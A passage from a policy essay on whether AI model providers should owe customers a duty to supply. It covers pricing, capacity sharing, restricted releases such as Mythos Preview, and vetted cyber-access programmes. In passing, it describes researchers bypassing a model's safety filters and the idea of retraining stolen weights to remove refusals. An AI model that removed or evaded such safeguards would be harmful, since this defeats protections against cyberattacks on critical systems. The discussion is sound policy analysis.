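In this invented case, most of the gap has innocent causes. The outside tool's users submitted longer files, and many worked far from the provider's servers or at busy times. The toolmaker had also bought a cheaper tier. The provider's tool reuses stored instructions and runs in the same building as the model. The remaining gap is 10 per cent, which is below the threshold.

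The last adjustment is the most debatable. Besanson and Celani accept that placing an application near the model, or letting it share stored text, can be a real efficiency. But if the provider won't sell outsiders the same arrangement, its own tool has an advantage they can't match however efficient they are. The auditor should ask whether the rival could have bought the same arrangement at the same price. If not, the relevant gap is 18 per cent, and the provider has to explain it.

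The denial rates need a different check. Suppose that, among closely matched requests, the provider denies 50 of 10,000 from its own tool and 80 of 10,000 from the outside one, a rate 60 per cent higher. If the true rates were equal and each denial were independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred tests. But denials tend to come in bursts, and a single hour could account for all 30 extra denials, so the auditor has to check whether the denials were spread across the week.

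A gap of exactly 15 per cent would be much harder to find. To distinguish a denial rate of 0.5 per cent from one of 0.575 per cent with reasonable confidence, the auditor would need about 150,000 requests from each tool. An outsider also can't send test requests through the provider's internal route. So the auditor needs the provider's logs and a way to verify them, but not the model's weights or the contents of anyone's code.

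The 15 per cent figure is an illustration. A provider that knew the threshold could keep its rivals 14 per cent slower indefinitely. A tool that completes each line as a programmer types may lose users over an even smaller delay, while the contract-review company's customers, who can wait a minute for a memo, would hardly notice a larger one.

### Who counts as similarly situated?

Ramzanali and Rajan write that under their rule Anthropic could not have restricted Windsurf's access to Claude. Their sample text leaves this uncertain because it doesn't define "similarly situated". The text bars providers from favouring companies they have a stake in, but doesn't specify whether a customer's ties to a rival developer can justify worse treatment. Anthropic would have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not similarly situated to other customers.

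Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, propose the narrower principle that a provider should not cut off a customer because the customer "competes in other areas". This would protect a company that makes a rival coding tool, but it would not clearly protect OpenAI's use of Claude to test GPT-5, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete in models.

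A statute would work better if it compared customers by what they buy and the risk they pose, regardless of what they sell. The relevant facts would be volume, tier of service, type of use, and any history of breaking the provider's terms. Under this test, Windsurf looked much like Cursor in June 2025 and would probably have kept its supply, at least until OpenAI completed the purchase. Cursor became a harder case once SpaceX owned it, because OpenAI could reasonably treat Musk's admission about distillation as a difference in risk. That might justify extra safeguards, but not necessarily cutting off supply.

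A provider could also use service tiers to get around the rule. It could offer its fastest service only to customers that use several trillion tokens a month, knowing that only its own application did. The condition would formally apply to everyone, so a regulator would have to ask whether large orders really cost that much less to serve. Warner's draft has useful wording for this because it requires fees and usage limits to be "reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity, and risk" of giving access.

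### Setting a price

A neutrality rule requires the provider to charge similar customers the same price, but it doesn't set that price. In the earlier example of a margin squeeze, the provider charges 60 for access and an outside toolmaker loses 5 per customer. The provider can comply by charging its own tool 60 as well. That tool then also loses 5 on paper, but the payment only moves between the provider's own accounts, and the provider still earns 25 overall.

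To prevent this, the law would have to require separate accounts for the provider's application and require the application to cover its costs at the price outsiders pay. Otherwise, a regulator would have to set the price of access. It could choose among three methods:

- **Running cost:** The price is 30, which is what the provider spends on running the model. Toolmakers do very well, but the provider recovers none of what it spent on training from these sales.
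- **Running cost plus a share of training:** The provider can recover its investment, but only if the regulator guesses sales correctly.
- **Retail price minus the cost of the application:** The price is 80 − 25 = 55, at which an equally efficient toolmaker breaks even.

The second method is the fairest in principle, but it is the most likely to fail in practice because it depends on a sales forecast. In the earlier example of a model that costs $1 billion to train, a regulator that expects sales of 1,000 trillion tokens sets the price at $2 per million, half for training and half for running the model. If a better model appears and the provider sells only half as much, it takes in $1 billion, spends $1.5 billion and loses $500 million. If it sells twice as much, it makes a profit of $1 billion and customers complain that the price was too high.

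Vipra and Korinek recognise most of these difficulties. A regulator may not know the provider's real costs, and those costs change quickly. A generous return encourages wasteful investment, while political pressure for a low price can lead the provider to invest too little or let quality fall. They suggest that the provider might instead propose prices for the regulator to approve, but the regulator would still need some idea of a reasonable price.

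The third method avoids the question of training costs and is probably the easiest to operate. It protects toolmakers from a squeeze but does nothing for programmers if 80 is already a monopoly price. It also needs a retail price to start from, and flat monthly subscriptions obscure that price.

### Sharing scarce computing power

The duty matters most when there isn't enough computing power for everyone. In his testimony, Ramzanali cites the telegraph company that Samuel Morse set up in 1846. Its bylaws promised that "the first to come shall be first served", with exceptions that included government messages in great public emergencies.

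Serving requests in the order they arrive works better for short messages than for AI agents that work for hours. A customer could send requests before it needed the results or resend them constantly to hold its place in the queue. If the provider sold reserved capacity instead, it could reserve most of it for its own application before telling anyone else it was on sale.

Cutting every request by the same percentage rewards customers who overstate their needs, though it looks fairer. Suppose that a provider can process 900 billion tokens a day. It needs 500 billion for its own coding tool, an outside toolmaker needs 300 billion and other customers need 200 billion. Everyone gets 90 per cent of what they asked for, so the outside toolmaker gets 270 billion. But if the outside toolmaker claims to need 600 billion, total requests rise to 1,300 billion and it gets 415 billion, more than it can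 use. That leaves 346 billion for the provider's tool and 138 billion for the other customers.

A regulator could base each customer's share of capacity on last month's use, which customers can't exaggerate so easily. That would penalise a startup that was doubling its business every month, the kind of company the duty is meant to protect. The regulator could reserve some capacity for growing customers, but it would then have to decide which of them deserved it.

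Training raises a bigger problem, because providers use many of the same chips to develop their next model. The neutrality statute restricts favouritism in the resources "used to make available a foundation model", which seems to leave training out. A provider could therefore move a third of its chips from customers to training without breaking any rule, as long as it cut service equally for everyone, including its own application. Extending the duty to training would close that gap, but a regulator would then decide how much AI research a company may do.

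### Models that outsiders can't yet buy

A provider breaks a neutrality rule only if it treats someone else better than the outside customer. If a new model is still in the laboratory and no application uses it, nobody has received better treatment. The sample statute therefore doesn't seem to require a provider to release a model.

The provider's obligations change once it puts the model into a product. The statute covers "version availability" and counts the provider's own applications as customers, so Anthropic could not give Claude Code a new Claude model three months before similarly situated coding tools got it. Besanson and Celani also treat a head start on features as discrimination. The natural rule is that the duty begins on the day the provider's own application starts using a model commercially.

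Internal use is harder to classify. If a provider's engineers use an unreleased model to write the next version of its coding tool, rivals face a better product, but that product doesn't run on the unreleased model. Treating those engineers as customers would in effect oblige the provider to sell every model it found useful, but excluding them would reward a provider for keeping its best model to itself.

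A limited release, such as that of Mythos 5, falls between these cases. A provider could have good reasons to restrict such a model, and the statute's security exceptions would presumably protect the provider once somebody corrected the drafting. But the provider would need to publish its criteria for choosing recipients. Otherwise, a security company that competed with one of the provider's products could not tell whether it had been refused access for safety or commercial reasons.

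### Lighter duties

Several of these problems disappear if the law protects customers from sudden changes without guaranteeing permanent supply. Under a minimum notice period, the provider would keep selling on the existing terms until the notice ran out, so no one would have to regulate the price or decide which customers are similarly situated.

Thirty days' notice is too short for many customers, including the contract-review company, which would spend most of that time on the first round of retesting. Ninety days would be more realistic, and it is only two weeks longer than the notice OpenAI offered Cursor. Given what happened to Windsurf, the law would also have to guarantee capacity during the notice period.

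A second duty would keep the service running while the two sides argued about a cut-off. Under Warner's draft, by contrast, a platform that rejects an agent on privacy or security grounds must explain why and allow 14 days to fix the problem, but it may keep the agent out in the meantime. The agent's provider can then appeal to the FTC. Keeping the agent out first makes sense when the software has access to people's bank accounts. But a model provider should by default keep supplying an established customer at the old price unless it can show an immediate danger.

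Continued service gives a customer more time to distil the model, but the risk depends heavily on the customer's size. Epoch AI estimated that distillation required around 4 billion tokens in one case. The contract-review company receives about 20 million output tokens a month and would need nearly 17 years to collect that many. A coding-tool company that spends $1 billion a year on tokens could collect them in a day. A sensible law would therefore let providers impose extra monitoring or usage limits on a very large customer, particularly one whose owner trains its own models, but would not let them cut off small customers immediately.

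Limits on the use of customers' data would cost providers the least to comply with but would perhaps be the hardest duty to enforce. Ramzanali and Wheeler would bar providers from building copycat products with data that customers generate or that providers collect by observing them. A provider accused of this could nearly always say that it had the idea independently. Rules about who may see the data would be easier to check, because the provider could keep individual customers' usage records away from its application teams and log each time someone opened them. But these rules wouldn't cover what an executive learns elsewhere, for example on a customer's board, as in Figma's case.

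## Would a duty to supply weaken safety or investment?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to sell the model to the general public. The company argued that the model was so good at hacking that defenders needed time to repair their software first. An open duty to supply might have prevented Anthropic from withholding it. Providers also object that nobody will spend billions on a model that competitors can demand to use. The strength of both objections depends on what the law makes a provider sell, and at what price.

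### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's researchers were more worried about the exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could combine several flaws into a complete attack, and that this was a main reason for the restricted release.

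Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens, about three times the current price of Fable 5.2.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and for most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access.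 Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place.

Some security experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt, and points out that the case for restricting the model fails if older models could do much the same.

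For exploits, they mostly couldn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found a step up in its own tests, in which Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks.

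The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities found was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for far more searching than usual, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

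Anthropic's fear was therefore reasonable, but a seven-month lead justifies a temporary restriction better than a permanent one. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI began vetting security customers two months before Glasswing, under a programme described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promises "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and argues that it would be wrong to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

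By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. For a verified defender, it wrote the exploit but would not try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stricter checks, would also try the exploit on a live website.

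The comparison is slightly too favorable to OpenAI. Anthropic was deciding who could use its best model at all, whereas OpenAI's decision only affected who would get fewer refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more willing to help than the public model, but not much more capable.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which it expanded in October, customers can apply for one of three tiers:

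| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic asks for | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity and a description of the work; account security from organisations | Two days |
| Red Team, for authorised attacks on a client's or one's own systems | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also background checks and evidence such as an accreditation or published research | Two weeks |
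| Specialized, for testing systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also proof of authority to test such systems | None; the US government takes part in the review |

### What a provider can control through an API

Suppose an employee of an approved testing firm starts using the model to attack a hospital. If the firm uses the model through an API, the provider knows whom it approved and can spot the suspicious requests, block them and close the account. If the employee has downloaded the weights, nobody else sees his requests, and he can retrain the model to remove its refusals and pass copies to his friends.

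Theft is also easier to contain with API access. Anthropic requires organisations in its security programme to replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a thief can use a stolen key for a week at most, whereas stolen weights keep working. API controls can fail, as the fake accounts and the June bypass of Fable 5 showed, but the provider can fix a filter for every customer at once.

A badly written duty to supply could weaken each of these controls. A toolmaker could demand the most permissive model for all its users, including people the provider has never checked. OpenAI may limit such models on third-party platforms because it sees less of who is using them and why. A customer could demand the same exemption from data retention that another customer has, which would leave the provider with nothing to inspect afterwards. A long notice period before access is cut off would let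 a suspected attacker keep working until the period ended.

A duty could also force the provider to accept doubtful applicants. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are criminals. The provider's checks catch 95 per cent of the criminals but also turn away 5 per cent of the honest applicants. The provider refuses 95 criminals and 495 honest people, so more than four in five refusals are mistakes. If a regulator then makes it reconsider, and it admits 400 of the honest applicants along with five more criminals, the number of criminals with access doubles from five to ten. The wider access may be worth the added risk for a model that writes slightly better phishing emails, but not for one that could shut down a power grid.

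Most disputes over access concern models that are already public. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2, with filters, to the general public, and selling it to a coding-tool company on the same terms adds little danger. The proposed statutes also make exceptions for security, though some need redrafting. Safety is a strong objection to a duty to sell restricted models to everyone, but a weak objection to a duty to sell public models to competitors.

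### Safety as a pretext

Madhavi Singh, writing in the competition policy outlet ProMarket, worries about the companies that Glasswing left out. Google could secure its browser before smaller rivals secured theirs, and CrowdStrike got a model that smaller security firms did not. She also finds it unclear how Anthropic decided what counted as critical, since Meta and Oracle were missing. She notes that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms it feared did not follow when it released the model.

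Another possible reason for the restriction is that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports this suspicion and Anthropic's reply that its motive was purely safety. The restriction certainly saved capacity. At Anthropic's later price, $100 million would buy at most four trillion input tokens, and nearly 200 of OpenAI's customers had each used a trillion by late 2025. But Anthropic could have had both reasons, and the outside tests support its safety explanation.

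The timing of Fable 5 is more awkward. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. A week later it put Fable 5 on public sale. The statement and the release are consistent if Fable 5's filters kept the hacking ability from the public. But a sceptical regulator would ask why Anthropic couldn't have sold a filtered version in April. Anthropic said at the time that it wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's filters within days, which suggests that this caution was sensible.

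Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay from a newsletter on technology strategy, accepts that the slow release was justified but predicts that Anthropic will cite safety as it restricts its API further and sells more through its own applications. The essay treats the company's belief in its safety arguments as sincere, though those arguments also suit its business. Sincerity doesn't help customers much, because a provider can honestly believe that only it should build powerful AI and still shut out competitors who would have done no harm. Fable 5's limits on AI development work are open to this suspicion because they hamper would-be rivals.

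Developers have begun to fear that Anthropic will hold back even basic features to favour its own products, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. So far these fears are about what the company might do. A Lawfare article by specialists in antitrust and computer security sensibly cautions that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate the security risks of opening their systems, but that some of the risks are real.

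### How could a regulator tell?

An American court would probably accept any conceivable safety reason for refusing access. A European authority, or a regulator under a new statute, could ask for evidence without having to determine the provider's motives.

The criteria published in Anthropic's October rules give outsiders a basis for comparing its decisions, which they hardly had in April. A testing firm can support its application with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm can instead show a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent client reference or test report. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so Anthropic still has discretion. But if it accepted ten firms and refused an eleventh that had the same evidence but competed with one of its products, it would need to explain why.

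The safety argument can also be tested against how the provider treats its own products. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and competes with other security tools. In June it ran on Opus 4.8 and other public models, which counts in Anthropic's favour. The safety argument would look much weaker if Anthropic moved Claude Security to a Mythos model and let customers question that model freely, while refusing outside products the same access. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for outside products that would let customers question a Mythos model in this way.

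A regulator should also ask whether the provider could verify users instead of refusing to supply the toolmaker. Anthropic already does this to some extent by letting security professionals it has verified use the first two tiers through third-party platforms built on Claude. That makes it harder to claim that safety requires cutting off a platform altogether.

Somebody outside the company has to judge the danger. A competition agency can't easily tell whether a model writes good exploits, but a technical body such as UK AISI can. The US government helps Anthropic review the highest tier, which is a partial outside check, but a French testing firm might not find that reassuring after the June export order. In its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects like this. Such a body could also make restrictions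 expire once comparable models were on general sale, unless the provider justified them again.

Appeal is the weakest part of the present arrangements. A refused applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, and Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An outside appeal would need to be quick, and partly confidential because a full explanation would show attackers how to pass next time. It would also make sense to suspend a suspected attacker's access before hearing the appeal, because they could do a lot of damage in two weeks, but that would be the wrong default for the contract-review company.

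### When competitors agree to restrict supply

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics code that forbade engineers to discuss prices until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that bad engineering could kill people. The Court rejected this defence, holding that competitors who agree to limit competition can't justify it by arguing that competition is dangerous, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition. The Court left room for professional rules that help a market work.

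If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to sell security models to small firms, they would risk the same answer, but each could probably adopt that policy alone. This is partly because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, while a single company's refusal falls under Section 2, whose tests are harder for a plaintiff to meet. The distinction also makes practical sense, because a firm that one provider turns away can try another, while an agreement would cut it off from all three.

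Singh argues that Glasswing was already such an agreement and might count as an illegal group boycott. Her argument seems weak, because Anthropic appears to have chosen the members itself, and most of them were its customers. A plaintiff would need evidence that the members had agreed among themselves to keep others out. Her concern about powerful companies sharing information privately is better founded. However, Anthropic later relaxed its confidentiality rules to let partners tell outsiders what they had found, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*. Singh suggests that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, a formal opinion on whether it would challenge a plan. The department issued several quickly for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic.

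Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, works through a similar problem, a pause in AI development:

- One company pauses on its own: there is little antitrust risk.
- Several companies sign an agreement to pause: there is a considerable risk that a court condemns it without weighing the benefits.
- Each company signs with the same outside auditor, and all pause if one model fails a test: this is still risky, but an independent auditor and objective tests improve the chances of a fuller hearing.
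- The law requires a pause: complying does not break antitrust law.

The same reasoning should apply to vetting customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar programmes, but that isn't proof of an agreement between them. If legislators want every provider to check who gets a dangerous model, they would do better to require it than to leave the companies to arrange it among themselves.

### Would the leaders invest less?

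Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train and has a 40 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, the developer earns $2 billion from customers who don't compete with it. It earns another $1 billion from its own applications if it can keep rival applications off the model, but only $400 million if it can't. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, after running costs:

| Rule | Ordinary customers | Own applications | Sales to rivals | Total if it succeeds | Expected return |
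|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer may refuse rivals | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.20 |
| It must supply them at its usual price | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.08 |
| It must supply them at running cost | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.96 |

The developer goes ahead under the first two rules but not the third. A riskier project, with a 35 per cent chance of success, would be worth $1.05 billion without a duty and about $0.95 billion with a duty to sell at the usual price. So even a mild duty can stop some projects, but only those that were barely worth attempting.

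Supporters of a duty to supply reply that providers already sell to rivals and would still be paid. Anthropic sold Claude to Cursor while building Claude Code, and it kept training new models. A law that only required providers to keep selling on their usual terms would change their income much less than a regulated price would.

This reply is sound but incomplete. The right to refuse supply may become more valuable if, as Stratechery argues, the lasting profits will come from owning the product that people use. A law that made it harder for a provider to favour its own product would then reduce the profits investors hope for.

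A strict neutrality rule would force providers to raise subscription prices or cut their API prices. Stratechery cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 subscription includes $8,000 worth of Claude tokens or $14,000 worth of tokens for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A toolmaker paying list price would spend 40 to 70 times as much as a subscriber for the same tokens, although most subscribers presumably use far less than the maximum. Stratechery thinks providers accept the losses on subscriptions partly because records of real use help them improve their models. The rule would make that data more expensive to collect, but the subscription discount makes it very hard for independent toolmakers to compete.

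Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, defends another source of investment, the partnerships between big technology companies and model developers. He calls them an efficient division of labour, in which the technology companies supply money and computers and the developers supply research. Most of these partnerships are not exclusive. Barnett sees little reason for antitrust intervention yet, and he points to Nokia and BlackBerry as market leaders that once looked unbeatable.

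Barnett makes a good case against breaking up these partnerships, but it is less relevant to whether Anthropic may cut off a coding company. If partners already accept that a developer will sell to their competitors, a duty to keep selling to outsiders should not worry them much. Nokia's fall took years, so it offers little reassurance to a startup with five days' notice.

The competition scholar Inge Graef argues that once a company's position is entrenched, little competition remains for the main market, so the law should protect competition among the products that depend on it. Zapata Sevilla objects that this would also stop a leader from expanding in ways that help consumers. A duty to sell at the usual price meets part of his objection, because the leader could still enter any market.

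### Would newcomers stop building?

A duty to supply might discourage investment by newcomers more than by leaders. Suppose a large toolmaker could build its own model for $200 million. The model would save it $80 million in tokens and protect it from a cut-off that would cost it $500 million. If the chance of a cut-off is 30 per cent, that protection is worth $150 million, so the total benefit is $230 million and the toolmaker builds. If a duty to supply reduces the chance to 5 per cent, the protection is worth only $25 million. The total benefit falls to $105 million, which is less than the cost of building, so the toolmaker keeps buying API access.

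The toolmaker is better off because it is nearly as safe without spending $200 million, but everyone else loses a possible supplier. A low regulated price would also shrink the $80 million saving, which would make this problem worse.

The contract-review company was never going to train a frontier model, so guaranteeing its supply doesn't keep a new model developer out of the market. The drawback comes almost entirely from protecting companies the size of Cursor. A law could therefore give small customers lasting protection and limit protection for large ones to a few years, much as the Google judgment gradually reduces competitors' use of Google's search results.

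Access can also help a company start building its own models, as Cursor did with Composer. The economist Martin Cave described a similar "ladder of investment" in telecoms, where newcomers start by leasing the incumbent's network and regulators gradually push them to build their own. AI customers would find this transition harder because their contracts forbid them to train competing models on the answers they buy. A duty to supply that left those bans in place would make customers' access more secure, but it would not make it easier for them to build their own models.

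A duty to supply could also hurt developers of open-weight models. One of their best selling points is that nobody can cut the customer off, and that would matter less if the law guaranteed supply from Anthropic or OpenAI. But they would keep some of that advantage, because such a guarantee would not have excused Anthropic from obeying the June export order.
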